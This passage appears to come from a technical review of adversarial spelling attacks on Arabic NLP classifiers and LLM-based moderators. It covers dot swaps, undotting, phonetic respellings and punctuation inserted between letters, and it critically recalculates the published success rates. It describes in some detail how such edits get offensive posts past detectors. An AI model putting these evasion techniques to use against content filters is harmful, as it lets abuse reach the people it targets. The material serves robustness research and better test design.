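The Bi-LSTM processes the text word by word in both directions, the CNN detects short, informative word sequences, and XLNet is a model related to BERT. The review results come from 1,280 texts. Attacking the five most important words instead of one lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy only a little further, to 48.4%, and the CNN's to 56.8%.

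In one printed example, a reviewer writes that they tried hard to read a book, failed, and found the story so strange that they stopped. Ar-Flip2 changed غريبة (*gharība*, "strange") to غزينة, which is not a word. The model's rating rose from 1 to 4, the highest possible, although the review is still clearly negative because the reviewer says they gave up on the book.

The dots themselves may have had little effect on these results. Both review classifiers store one vector per whole word, and as Alshemali and Kalita explain, any misspelling outside the vocabulary gets the same "unknown" vector. A random wrong letter would therefore lower accuracy just as much as a similar-looking one, and the resemblance only helps the human reader. The fourth step also has no basis for choosing among the misspellings unless one of them is in the vocabulary. A second wrong letter lowered accuracy by another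 four or five points, possibly because some one-letter misspellings are common enough in book reviews to have their own vectors and because the filter rejected every one-letter version of some words.

BERT and XLNet split words into pieces, so their results are more relevant to current classifiers. They are also more surprising, because a single wrong letter changed the label of a quarter of the news articles that BERT had classified correctly, even though articles in the dataset average 275 words. Laatyaoui and Saber's one-word attack on a BERT classifier, which also chose the word by ranking, succeeded only about 3% of the time on book reviews.

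The sample size may be part of the reason. All four news accuracies after the attack (67.5%, 65%, 75% and 72.5%) are exact multiples of 2.5%. Any accuracy measured on 40 articles would be, but with the 1,280 articles that Alshemali and Kalita report, it would be an odd coincidence. The review accuracies don't follow this pattern. With 40 articles, an accuracy of 67.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. BERT's drop would still be too large to be chance, but its size would be very uncertain. Alshemali and Kalita also do not name the versions of BERT and XLNet they used. XLNet was originally released for English, and a model with little Arabic in its vocabulary would be unusually fragile.

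Alshemali and Kalita believe that people can read the altered texts, and cite as support research in which jumbled letters slowed English readers by about 11%. But a jumbled word still contains all of its letters, while swapping dots replaces one letter with another. One such word in a 60-word review is unlikely to hinder readers, but swapping dots throughout a text could.

### Swapped letters throughout a tweet

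Alajmi and colleagues' version, which they call the "visual" attack, swaps look-alike letters throughout a tweet instead of in one chosen word. The success rates are again accurate only if the attack corrected no wrong labels.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 0% | 100% | 31% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 17% | 82% | 38% |
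| mBERT | 87% | 48% | 45% | 18% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 73% | 22% | 43% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 86% | 13% | 45% |

MARBERT lost 13 points when dots were changed or removed, compared with 5 points in the diacritic test and 2 in the sound-based spelling test. AraBERT scored 0% in the dot test and 2% in the diacritic test. These scores suggest that the program searched for changes that flipped the label or that the attacked sample was unbalanced.

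The attack changed different amounts of text for different models, so the ranking is only approximate. Still, MARBERT and XLM-T seem more robust than AraBERT and CAMeLBERT, because they kept more of their accuracy even though more of their input was changed. Alajmi and colleagues' explanation for MARBERT's robustness, that it was trained on noisy tweets, is more convincing here than it was for diacritics. Tweets contain many typing errors, including wrong dots, and MARBERT's preprocessing does not remove them. XLM-T, which came second, was also trained on tweets.

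Alajmi and colleagues illustrate their attacks with a proverb, الصديق هو من يواسيك وقت الضيق ("A friend is one who comforts you in times of hardship"). It has 24 letters and five spaces, and 13 of the letters have a partner that differs only in dots. Changing all 13 would give a perturbation rate of 13/29, or 45%, which is MARBERT's average. So if each replacement counts as one edit, the program must have changed nearly every letter it could in many of MARBERT's tweets. If each counts as two, as the paper's discussion suggests, it changed about half of those letters.

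Either amount would make a tweet hard to read, and probably harder than an undotted one, because a wrong dot points to a different letter while a missing dot leaves the reader to guess. The first word of the proverb, الصديق, could become الضذبف, which nobody would recognize on its own. A tweet that people cannot read is not a valid adversarial example. Such heavy changes also make it harder to attribute MARBERT's 86% to an ability to handle noisy spelling, and memorized test tweets may partly explain the result.

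A tester can avoid the problem by capping the number of swaps, for instance at one per word in at most three words, and having native speakers label the altered texts. Reporting accuracy at each number of swaps would also let readers compare models at the same amount of change.

### Undotting a whole text

An attacker can undot an entire post with an app, without any search or queries to the model, so undotting is far more practical than Ar-Flip for getting past a filter. Rom and Bar based their account of the practice partly on a 2021 blog post by Gerald Drißner about dotless posts on Palestine. They do not estimate how many people write this way or how often it defeats a real filter.

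One experiment measured how removing dots affects a classifier. CAMeLBERT-Mix was fine-tuned on ordinary dotted text for two tasks, then tested on texts with all the dots removed. In the first task, the model labels tweets from the ArSarcasm-v2 dataset as positive, negative or neutral. In the second, named-entity recognition, it marks the names of people, places and organizations in the ANERcorp dataset. Both tasks are scored by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

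| Task | Dotted text | Undotted text | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 70.55 | 44.86 | 36% |
| Named entities | 81.39 | 9.16 | 89% |

Rom and Bar attribute both losses to unknown tokens. In their sample sentence, which translates as "Qaruh is one of the nine Kuwaiti islands in the Kuwaiti territorial waters", ten of the 12 Arabic words could become unknown tokens. Each of the ten contains at least one archaic shape, and if CAMeLBERT's vocabulary lacks those shapes, WordPiece replaces each word with the same unknown token. Of the other two words, إحدى ("one") has no dots and is unchanged. الجزر ("the islands") becomes الحرر, which is wrong but consists of ordinary letters, so the tokenizer can still split it into known pieces.

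The characters in this test come from a conversion table that Rom and Bar made by choosing the closest undotted character for each letter. Real posts may contain others. For example, an app could replace *b*, *t*, *n* and *y* in the middle of a word with alif maqsura (ى), which has no dots there. The result would look the same on screen as text with U+066E, but every Arabic model has alif maqsura in its vocabulary, so the tokenizer would split the word into pieces instead of marking it as unknown. Tests of filters for social media should use characters copied from real undotted posts.

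A test can also measure the two effects of undotting separately, using two versions of the text. One would undot only the letters that become other ordinary letters, such as ج and ش, and the other only those that become archaic shapes. The first would show how well the model handles wrong but familiar letters, and the second how much its performance drops because of gaps in its vocabulary. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

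### Why named entities suffered more

A sentiment classifier gives one label to the whole tweet, so it can use whatever information remains without the dots. Some useful words have no dots to begin with, including لا ("no"), ممل ("boring") and رائع ("wonderful"), and one of them may be enough to classify the tweet. Rom and Bar removed web addresses, user names and hashtags from the tweets but do not mention removing emojis, so emojis could also have helped the classifier.

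An entity recognizer has to label every word separately. In the sample sentence, the name of the island, قاروه, becomes the same unknown token as the words for "in" and "which". The model could still recognize a name from the words around it, as an English reader could guess that a blank after "Dr." is probably a name, but most of those words are unknown too. Names of several words are harder still, because the usual scoring method gives credit only if the model marks the whole name correctly.

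The gap also looks larger than it is because a model that ignores the text would score higher on sentiment than on entity recognition. The sentiment score is the average of the F1 for positive tweets and the F1 for negative ones. If half the tweets are negative, a model that labels every tweet negative scores 33, by the same calculation that gives TunBERT's 0.33 in the homograph test, and 44.86 is not far above that. An entity recognizer that marks no names scores 0. Measured from these baselines, undotting removed most of both models' performance.

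### Missing information and unfamiliar characters

Undotting could lower a classifier's accuracy because the dots contain information it needs, or because it was not trained on undotted text. Training and testing a model on undotted text separates these causes because it removes the second.

Al-Shaibani and Ahmad (2025), in *Dotless Arabic Text for Natural Language Processing*, compared models trained with and without dots and found similar performance across several tokenization methods. Removing the dots made the vocabularies smaller, in some cases by half. Alomari and colleagues repeated the comparison on more tasks with small networks trained from scratch. The models in the first two rows of the table take whole words as input, and the one in the third row takes single letters.

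| Task | Accuracy with dots | Accuracy without dots |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of book reviews, two labels | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| Topic of news articles, seven labels | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Meter of classical poems, 16 labels | 96.0% | 94.6% |

The sentiment test had only 2,338 reviews, so a difference of a point or two on it is not meaningful. Performance on the poems fell a little more, but the undotted letters were still nearly sufficient. Part-of-speech tagging, which like entity recognition requires a decision about every word, also worked almost as well without dots, with an accuracy of 93.8%.

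These results suggest that CAMeLBERT's collapse on undotted text came mostly from the unfamiliar characters. Rom and Bar's experiments also support this, because editing the tokenizer to accept undotted words recovered much of the loss in both tasks without further training. The comparison is imperfect because Alomari and colleagues' sentiment models were much weaker than a modern BERT classifier, and a stronger model might use distinctions that theirs missed.

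Alomari and colleagues also tested whether it matters which letters share a shape, and found that arbitrary groupings worked about as well as the historical ones. They generated thousands of random mappings from the letters to the same 19 undotted shapes, so unrelated letters could become the same character. They trained models on the four mappings with the highest and lowest entropy. On whole words, sentiment accuracy with these mappings ranged from 74.6% to 76.8%, compared with 75.9% for normal text.

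Dot changes fool classifiers and not people partly because only people see the shapes of the letters. Readers can follow undotted text because ٮ looks like ب. A classifier receives only code points, which don't show that ٮ (U+066E) is closer to ب than to any other letter. It can learn that two characters are related only by seeing them in similar contexts, and ordinary training text almost never contains archaic dotless letters like ٮ.

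### Dot changes against bot detectors and language models

The studies above tested small models fine-tuned for one task. *Evading Detection or Triggering False Alarms?*, a 2026 conference paper, also attacked open language models, including Mistral, that it used to detect bots and moderate content. It tested the attack, which automatically moves or changes the dots on letters, on Telegram messages and existing Arabic datasets.

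The paper reports "significant drops" in accuracy for both the language models and older sentiment classifiers, even with small changes, and describes the attack success rate as "satisfactory". These terms are too vague to compare with the results for Ar-Flip or undotting, but the drops indicate that the weakness is not confined to BERT-style models.

The likely cause is that the altered word splits into pieces the model has rarely seen together, or into the pieces of another word. Unknown tokens are probably not the cause, because a swap produces only ordinary letters and models like Mistral usually fall back on bytes for any others. If the splitting is to blame, larger models with more Arabic in their training text should be better at inferring the intended word from context, as they were with diacritics. The strongest current models are far more capable than the open models in this study,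 so its results are not a good estimate of how they would perform.

Bot detection also changes what counts as a valid attack, because the correct label depends on who wrote the message and stays the same even if a respelling changes the meaning. A bot operator only needs the message to remain readable enough to influence people. People in conflict-affected regions also change their dots to get past moderation, so a detector that treats odd dots as a sign of automation would raise the false alarms mentioned in the title by flagging these people as bots. A test of such a detector should therefore include dot changes in messages from real people and report how many it wrongly flags.

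## Spelling by sound and by dialect

A word spelled by sound may look odd, but a reader who pronounces it hears the intended word, unlike a word with swapped dots, which looks roughly right but sounds wrong. Arabic speakers routinely spell by sound, so a tester has to know which spellings are ordinary before treating any of them as an attack.

### Why a dialect word has several spellings

A dialect writer can follow either the sound of a word or the spelling of the related MSA word. "Heart" is قلب (*qalb*) in MSA, but people in Beirut pronounce the *q* as a glottal stop, the sound that hamza represents. *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) explains that they may write ألب, as they say it, or keep قلب. *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization* (Alhafni, Al-Towaity and colleagues, 2024) calls this "spontaneous orthography". One person may even spell the same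 word in two ways in a single sentence, according to *Curras + Baladi* (2022), which describes a collection of Levantine text.

Long words can be spelled in more ways. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn et al., 2026) reprints a list of 26 spellings of the Egyptian word for "he does not say it", with the number of Google results for each in 2017. The most common, مبيقولهاش, had about 26,000. The spellings differ in whether they separate the negative *ma*, which long vowels they include, and how they represent the glottal stop. All the spellings with more than 100 results keep the ق of MSA instead of replacing it with a hamza. A test that spelled this word strictly by sound would therefore use forms that Egyptians rarely write.

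Linguists designed the Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic (CODA) as a common spelling for the dialects, but most writers do not use it. Alhafni and colleagues worked with 10,000 sentences from Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis, each in its original spelling and in CODA. In their development set, the word error rate between the two versions is 27%. Many of the differences involve spaces and forms of alef. Writing ت (*t*) for ث (*th*) is also among the ten most common differences in Beirut and Cairo, but swapping a plain consonant for an emphatic one is not.

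### Three changes to one sentence

Emphatic consonants are pronounced with the back of the tongue raised, which gives them a darker sound. Three of them have close plain counterparts: ص and س (*s*), ض and د (*d*), and ط and ت (*t*). The MSA sentence هذا الفستان جميل, "This dress is pretty", can show how swapping the letters in a pair differs from other changes based on sound or dialect.

| Change | Before | After | Same word? |
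|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling by sound | هذا "this" | هادا | yes |
| Plain consonant made emphatic | الفستان "the dress" | الفسطان | yes |
| Dialect word in place of an MSA word | جميل "pretty" | حلو | no |

Abo Mokh and colleagues accept فسطان as a variant in their guidelines for translators, but an emphatic swap can also produce a different word. Replacing the first letter of صيف (*ṣayf*, "summer") gives سيف (*sayf*, "sword"). Under their guidelines, a spelling is an error if it makes the text harder to understand or changes its meaning. They also warn that swaps between letters that look alike but sound different are probably errors, which would rule out most of the dot swaps in Ar-Flip as acceptable variants.

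Replacing an MSA form with a dialect form is still a spelling test if the word and the grammar stay the same. CODA's list of regular sound correspondences is a practical check that the word is the same. *ZAEBUC-Spoken* (2024) describes CODA as using this list to take a dialect word's root consonants from its MSA relative. If the correspondences connect the two forms, as with هذا and هادا, the tester has changed only the spelling. They do not connect جميل with حلو, so a classifier's failure on حلو may be due to unfamiliar vocabulary rather than spelling.

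The word for "two" in one of Alhafni and colleagues' sentences shows both cases. The Beirut, Cairo and Doha versions use تنان, اتنين and اثنين, which are all forms of the MSA word, while the Rabat version uses a different word, جوج. Dialects can also differ from MSA in grammar. In "he does not say it", MSA uses a separate negative word, while Egyptian wraps the negation around the verb. A sentiment classifier that misses the Egyptian negation has failed to handle a change in grammar as well as in spelling.

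Tests with new words are still useful, but they need a check that the label is still correct. For *AHaSIS* (2025), a sentiment analysis competition, the organizers had 538 MSA hotel reviews translated into Saudi and Moroccan dialect, and native speakers confirmed that each translation kept the original sentiment. *DialectSentEval 2026* (Ezzini, Abudalfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with five dialects. Its organizers put all versions of a sentence in either the training set or the test set, so that no model was tested on another version of a sentence it had trained on. Respelled copies of a tweet also need to be kept together in one set.

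### Sound-based edits to book reviews

Laatyaoui and Saber based their attack on mistakes in Arabic writing. The attack uses Gao and colleagues' combined score to rank the words of a review, then changes one character in the most important word. If that word contains any of the six letters in the three plain and emphatic pairs, the attack replaces one with its partner, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise it adds an alef to the end of the word. One stronger version changes the two most important words in this way, and another changes the five most important.

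The alef rule is less grounded in real mistakes than the letter swaps are. Laatyaoui and Saber point out that writers insert an alef in هذا because they hear a long *a*, and drop the silent alef at the end of عملوا ("they worked"). Neither mistake adds an alef to the end of a word. People add one after a final *w*, but seldom after other letters. A final alef can be a correct grammatical ending on an indefinite noun, so some of the altered words are ordinary Arabic in the wrong grammatical form.

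The reviews came from BRAD, a collection of more than 156,000 Goodreads book reviews, mostly in MSA. Ratings of 1 and 2 counted as negative, and 4 and 5 as positive. The researchers used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and cut the reviews to an average of about 33 words. Accuracy before the attack was 74.08%.

| Change | Choice of word | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
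|---|---|---|---|
| Swap or alef, one word | ranked | 71.84% | 3.0% |
| Swap or alef, two words | ranked | 70.86% | 4.3% |
| Swap or alef, five words | ranked | 69.23% | 6.5% |
| Swap only, one word | ranked | 72.97% | 1.5% |
| Alef only, one word | ranked | 72.35% | 2.3% |
| Swap or alef, one word | random | 72.88% | 1.6% |
| Two letters trade places, one word | random | 72.34% | 2.3% |

The count of 696 successful attacks supports the 3.0% figure for one edit. A fifth of the 156,000 reviews is about 31,000. The model labeled about 23,000 of those correctly, and 696 is 3.0% of 23,000. Even with five edits, which affect about one word in seven, more than 90% of the correctly labeled reviews kept their label.

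In words that contain one of the six letters, swapping a letter lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as adding an alef. Laatyaoui and Saber conclude that adding an alef works better, because the alef-only attack lowered accuracy more overall (1.73 points against 1.11). But the swap-only attack leaves a review unchanged if its top word has none of the six letters. The full attack differs from it only on those reviews, where the added alefs account for 2.24 − 1.11 = 1.13 points. The other 0.60 points of the alef-only drop must therefore come from words that do contain one of the six letters, and swaps in those same words lowered accuracy by 1.11 points.

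Using similar-sounding letters did not make the attack stronger. When words were chosen at random, sound-based edits lowered accuracy by 1.20 points and exchanging two arbitrary letters lowered it by 1.74. The full attack did better because it ranked words instead of choosing them at random. Laatyaoui and Saber also ran Alshemali and Kalita's look-alike attack on the same classifier with the same number of edits, which reduced accuracy to 69.8%, a success rate of 5.8%.

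One edit also lowered precision for positive reviews more than recall, by 3.03 points compared with 1.01. If the two classes were equal in size, about three quarters of the lost accuracy came from negative reviews that the model now labeled positive. This may be because a negative review often depends on a single word such as "not", while praise tends to be spread over several words, but the paper does not test this.

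### A classifier built on an English model

The attacked classifier was a fine-tuned version of bert-base-uncased, which Google built for English. Its vocabulary probably contains little Arabic beyond single letters, so it would split an Arabic word into little more than single letters. Changing one letter would then change only one token. In an Arabic model, the same edit could replace a whole-word token with several fragments. The attack's 3% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier built on an Arabic model would resist it.

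The model's starting accuracy also suggests that it handles Arabic poorly. On LABR, another collection of book reviews with two labels, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues report 91.2% for mBERT and 92.0% for AraBERT. Their reviews were different and not cut to 33 words, so only part of the gap is due to the model.

The transfer test is the only result for an Arabic model. AraBERT also misclassified 31.47% of the reviews on which the attack had succeeded, but these were only about 1% of all the reviews attacked. A direct attack on AraBERT could do better because it would rank the words by AraBERT's own probabilities.

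### How often readers noticed

Laatyaoui and Saber tested 100 altered reviews on 20 native speakers. Fifty had sound-based changes, and the other 50 were the same reviews altered with look-alike letters instead. No reader saw both versions of a review. The readers detected 44% of the sound-based changes and 52% of the visual ones, which the researchers take as evidence that sound-based changes are more natural.

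With 50 reviews per attack, these figures are 22 and 26 detections. The difference has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no difference or with readers noticing the sound-based changes more often. A test would need about 600 reviews per attack to have a good chance of confirming a true difference of eight points.

This assumes one judgment per review, which the paper does not state but its other percentages support. Readers missed 69% of the added alefs and 33% of the letter swaps, which is consistent with 22 of 32 alefs and 6 of 18 swaps. Together these make up the 28 undetected changes among 50 reviews.

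The same breakdown undermines the claim about sound. Readers noticed about two thirds of the swaps between plain and emphatic letters, compared with 52% for look-alike letters, although 18 swaps are too few to establish a difference. The attack's overall detection rate was lower because readers noticed the added alefs much less often than the swaps. That gap is large enough that it is probably real, even in this small sample.

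The test also had no unaltered reviews as a control, so part of the 44% and 52% could be false alarms caused by ordinary typing errors.

### Phonetic changes to tweets

Alajmi and colleagues say their phonetic attack replaces characters to change a tweet's dialect, and they mention masculine and feminine pronouns as a common difference between dialects. Their example looks more like misspelling. It adds a hamza to "the" and an alef to "he", turning الصديق هو ("the friend is") into ألصديق هوا. The second change matches a common pronunciation of the word, but neither replaces an MSA word with a dialect one.

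The example is also milder than the average attack in the test. Its two edits to a 29-character sentence give a perturbation rate of 7%, compared with averages of 17% to 37% in the test. The altered tweets must therefore have contained many more changes, possibly including new words. The success rates below assume that the attack did not correct any wrong labels.

| Model | Arabic training text | Arabic vocabulary entries | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate |
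|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | tweets in MSA and dialects | 100,000 | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| AraBERT | MSA | 60,000 | 94% | 91% | 3% |
| XLM-T | web text, then tweets | 14,000 | 94% | 80% | 15% |
| mBERT | MSA Wikipedia | 5,000 | 87% | 65% | 25% |
| CAMeLBERT | MSA, dialects, classical | 30,000 | 95% | 64% | 33% |

The average drop in the phonetic test is 14 points, compared with 49 or 50 for diacritics and look-alike letters. AraBERT lost only 3 points in the phonetic test but scored 2% and 0% against the other two attacks. The amount of altered text does not explain this difference, because AraBERT's perturbation rate was 28% in the phonetic test and 31% in the look-alike test. The number of tweets in the phonetic test is unknown. In a sample of about a hundred, AraBERT and MARBERT would differ by a single tweet, but CAMeLBERT's loss would still be well beyond chance.

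### Whether dialect in the training text explains the ranking

Alajmi and colleagues attribute mBERT's weakness to its training on MSA alone, but the table fits this explanation poorly. AraBERT was also trained only on MSA and lost almost nothing. CAMeLBERT lost the most, which Alajmi and colleagues call surprising because its training text included dialects. A third of that text, 5.8 billion of 17.3 billion words, is dialectal. Inoue and colleagues list telephone transcripts, online comments, text messages and tweets among the sources, so it included a good deal of informal spelling.

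Vocabulary size fits the results a little better. With CAMeLBERT excluded, the more Arabic entries a model's vocabulary had, the less the model lost. A larger vocabulary may contain more spelling variants as whole words. But four models are very few, and AraBERT's vocabulary did not prevent look-alike letters from reducing its accuracy to zero. MARBERT also benefits from its tokenizer, which removes the hamza from ألصديق and so undoes half of the change in the printed example.

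Training on dialect seems to help with natural dialect text. In the competition that Ezzini and colleagues describe, models trained on dialectal social media consistently beat general MSA models. The winner used MARBERT version 2 and reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.87. But the reviews in the competition differ from MSA in vocabulary and grammar, so a model that classifies them well may still fail on a familiar word in an unfamiliar spelling.

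Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, came closer to isolating spelling. They trained the language model Llama 2 further on mostly standard text, either clean or with artificial changes, and then trained simple classifiers on its internal vectors. Average accuracy on Arabic dialect sentiment rose from 54.5% to 59.1% after training on clean text and to 59.0% after training on text with sound-based changes. In German, where the test dialects differ from the standard mainly in spelling, accuracy at recognizing users' requests was 65.4% with clean text, 67.4% with sound-based changes and 71.2% with random letter changes. This is consistent with Arabic dialects differing from MSA in too many other ways for training on respelled words to help much.

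Inoue and colleagues have released CAMeLBERT models that would allow a more direct test. One was trained on 54 gigabytes of dialectal text and another on 54 gigabytes of MSA, with the same tokenizer and training settings. A tester could fine-tune both on the same tweets, then test them on identical respellings, first with only the spelling changed and then with dialect words substituted. If the dialect model lost less performance on the respellings, its training text would be the likely reason.

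Large language models can handle much bigger differences between dialects. Abo Mokh and colleagues had 250 school math problems translated into MSA and five dialects. GPT-5.4 solved 90% of the MSA versions and between 84% and 93% in each dialect, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% in MSA to 39% in Moroccan. Solving a math problem requires understanding most of its words, so GPT-5.4 evidently reads everyday dialect spelling well. The translators wrote naturally, though, and did not choose spellings to mislead the model.

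## Testing hate-speech and offensive-language detectors

Platforms may delete abusive posts or suspend the accounts behind them, so people who post abuse have a reason to choose spellings that readers understand but detectors miss. Rom and Bar describe users who do this by removing the dots from letters in their posts to get past filters.

Offensive language includes insults, profanity and threats of any kind. Hate speech is a narrower category, which *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) defines as abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or nationality, or at people because they belong to one.

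An offensive comment may contain only one offensive word, and if a respelling hides that word from the model, the rest may look like an ordinary sentence. A sentiment classifier can lose one positive word from a favorable book review and still get the label right, because such reviews usually contain several. In *Investigating Offensive Language Detection in a Low-Resource Setting with a Robustness Perspective*, Abdellaoui, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2024) collected Moroccan comments with a median length of nine words. Their program for finding the most important words in a comment often picked the offensive one.

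### Missed abuse and false alarms

When a detector misses abuse, the people it was aimed at have to read it. A false alarm restricts someone who did nothing wrong, possibly a person who quoted abuse to object to it. Röttger and colleagues warn that flagging such replies could undermine efforts to fight hate. A false alarm does little harm if a moderator reads the post before acting, but more if the system deletes the post automatically.

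Overall accuracy combines the two errors, so it can hide a serious failure when abuse is rare. In this invented example, a detector classifies 1,000 comments, 50 of them offensive, and the people who wrote those 50 then disguise their spelling.

| Comments | Flagged before | Not flagged before | Flagged after | Not flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 offensive | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 950 harmless | 20 | 930 | 20 | 930 |

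Accuracy falls only from 97% to 94%, but recall, the share of offensive comments that the detector flags, falls from 80% to 20%. A detector that flagged nothing would have 95% accuracy. The attack success rate is 3% for all comments labeled correctly at first (30 of 970) but 75% for the offensive ones among them (30 of 40). A useful test therefore reports results for offensive and harmless comments separately. It should also respell some harmless comments, because ordinary users also make typing errors and stretch words.

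### Dots and spaces in Moroccan comments

Abdellaoui and colleagues built their detector for Darija, or Moroccan Arabic. They gathered 20,402 tweets and YouTube comments, and annotators labeled 38% of them offensive. About three quarters of the comments are in Arabic script, and nearly all the rest are in Latin letters. The best detector used DarRoBERTa, a small language model for Darija.

The attack ranked words with a version of Gao and colleagues' combined score that ignores the sign, and usually altered the two highest-ranked words. An annotator checked that the altered text was still readable. The table shows the most damaging changes.

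| Change | Labels changed | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Dots between letters | 29.4% | 65% | 57% | 82% |
| Spaces between letters | 24.5% | 72% | 83% | 75% |
| Random character in place of a letter | 18.3% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| One character changed | 17.9% | 76% | 82% | 80% |
| Space between two words deleted | 16.1% | 79% | 84% | 82% |
| Vowels repeated | 13.4% | 77% | 72% | 90% |
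| One word replaced by "unknown" | 10.6% | 82% | 88% | 84% |

The dots in this test are full stops inserted between letters, not the dots that are part of Arabic letters. The attack turns كتاب ("book") into ك.ت.ا.ب, which separates the letters but leaves the dots on ت and ب unchanged. A reader notices the change at once and can still read the word. The row for one changed character combines deletions, insertions, swaps and replacements, so it does not isolate the effect of letter dots either.

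Abdellaoui and colleagues define the success rate as the percentage of labels that change, which includes wrong labels that the attack happened to correct. The usual attack success rate is the share of originally correct labels that become wrong. It can be calculated from the reported figures because, with only two labels, every change either makes a correct label wrong or a wrong label correct. For dots, 29.4% of labels changed and accuracy fell 20 points from 85%, so 24.7% of all labels became wrong and 4.7% became correct. The usual success rate is therefore 24.7/85, which is also 29%. The same calculation gives 22% for spaces and 16% for one changed character.

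Dots and spaces seem to have caused opposite errors. Spaces lowered recall by 15 points, so the detector missed more abuse. Dots lowered precision by 28 points, so a much larger share of the comments it flagged were harmless. In one example, the detector changed its label to "offensive" for a comment asking God to forgive educators once two of the words had dots between their letters. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate such dots with attempts to hide abuse.

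This explanation is doubtful if the dots were missing from the data used to train the model to detect abuse. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection* (Ouali, Raisi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with one author in common, reports that the original dataset was cleaned by removing punctuation and shortening any run of a repeated letter to two. DarRoBERTa's earlier training data could still have included dotted words. But if the cleaning deletes dots without leaving a space, applying it to the attacked words would have restored them exactly, so the 29% probably applies to a detector without its own preprocessing.

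The published precision and recall also need caution. Together with accuracy, they determine what share of the test comments was offensive. That share should be the same in every row, but it is 58% for the unaltered comments, 44% for dots and 69% for spaces. At least some of the published scores must be wrong, so the changed labels are safer to rely on than the balance between missed abuse and false alarms.

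Changes to whole words had less effect. Replacing a word with a related one changed 1.1% of labels, and adding filler words such as "I mean" changed 7.9%. The 1.1% figure comes from only 1,000 comments.

### Large language models on the same dialect

Ouali and colleagues combined the Moroccan comments with an older collection, OMCD, that also counts implied contempt as offensive. To make the labels match, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to relabel the 14,114 comments they kept from the first collection. Native speakers reviewed the 2,626 comments whose new label differed from the original and changed 1,024 of the labels. Ibrahimi and Mourhir (2025), in *Moroccan Darija Offensive Language Detection Dataset*, explain that they also discarded some harmless comments to balance the classes.

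The balanced test set makes precision look better than it would be on a real platform. GPT-4o mini, the best model, had 88% precision and 88% recall, which in a balanced set means it flagged 12% of harmless comments. If only 50 of 1,000 comments were offensive, the same detector would flag 44 of them and 114 harmless ones, and its precision would be 28%.

The researchers fine-tuned 15 models, whose F1-scores on unaltered comments ranged from 0.50 for the smaller Llama 2 to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini. They attacked four of these models, GPT-4o mini and three with more specialized training in Arabic, including AtlasChat, which is designed for Moroccan Arabic (Darija). Larger and newer models were not always better detectors. DarijaBERT, a small BERT model for Darija, scored about 0.86 on the same data, higher than every model except GPT-4o mini.

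The researchers ran 13 attacks, each on 1,778 test comments. Seven needed no access to a model's parameters. For most of the other six, the researchers used DarijaBERT's parameters to find damaging changes, then tried the altered comments on four larger models. They call these white-box attacks, but against the larger models these are transfer attacks. The table gives the F1-score after seven of the 13 attacks, with the reported success rate in parentheses.

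| Attack | AtlasChat | ArabianGPT | Falcon Arabic | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Dots between letters | 0.78 (22.7%) | 0.77 (17.6%) | 0.76 (19.5%) | 0.85 (14.3%) |
| Spaces between letters | 0.78 (23.2%) | 0.77 (17.3%) | 0.78 (18.7%) | 0.85 (14.1%) |
| Vowels repeated | 0.80 (19.7%) | 0.80 (13.8%) | 0.81 (10.3%) | 0.87 (12.8%) |
| Letters replaced by keyboard neighbors | 0.78 (22.3%) | 0.77 (19.6%) | 0.78 (17.9%) | 0.78 (20.8%) |
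| Letter inserted, using DarijaBERT | 0.75 (29.5%) | 0.75 (22.6%) | 0.75 (27.5%) | 0.75 (22.4%) |
| Synonyms for two words | 0.69 (20.7%) | 0.70 (18.0%) | 0.80 (10.6%) | 0.73 (15.8%) |
| Whole comment paraphrased | 0.64 (29.9%) | 0.66 (28.5%) | 0.80 (12.0%) | 0.71 (24.0%) |

Paraphrases had the highest success rate, 29.9%, but they don't test spelling changes. Among the character attacks, the highest rate was 29.5% for those that used DarijaBERT and 23.2% for those that didn't. Dots were less effective than in the earlier study, though the two tests used different models and data. Ouali and colleagues write that the attack put the dots in two random words, so it may have missed the offensive one.

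The success rates are hard to interpret because they may include comments that the model had already mislabeled. Adding a neutral sentence to each comment left GPT-4o mini's precision, recall and F1 at 0.88, so it mislabeled roughly 12% of the comments both before and after. The reported success rate for that change is 11.6%. The drop in F1 is a safer guide. GPT-4o mini's F1 fell by 3 points with dots or spaces, 10 with keyboard errors and 13 with inserted letters.

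Synonyms and paraphrases hurt three of the models more than any character change did. On the paraphrases, recall fell from 84% to 52% for AtlasChat and from 88% to 59% for GPT-4o mini. Falcon Arabic barely changed, which Ouali and colleagues attribute to its broad training on Arabic and its dialects, but it still dropped 6 points on text with inserted letters.

Some of the new labels may also have been correct. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and in one example it turned a blunt remark about a man's bad manners into a comment that his behavior shows a lack of respect, which a moderator might allow. One synonym replacement changed a verb meaning roughly "backfires on" to one meaning "humiliates", and DarijaBERT then labeled the comment offensive. Two native speakers rated how well the altered comments kept their meaning, but the researchers do not report asking them whether each comment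 was still offensive.

GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so its results are more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how a new model would perform. Fine-tuning even this older model on altered comments raised its F1 to 0.91.

### A joint detector for tweets

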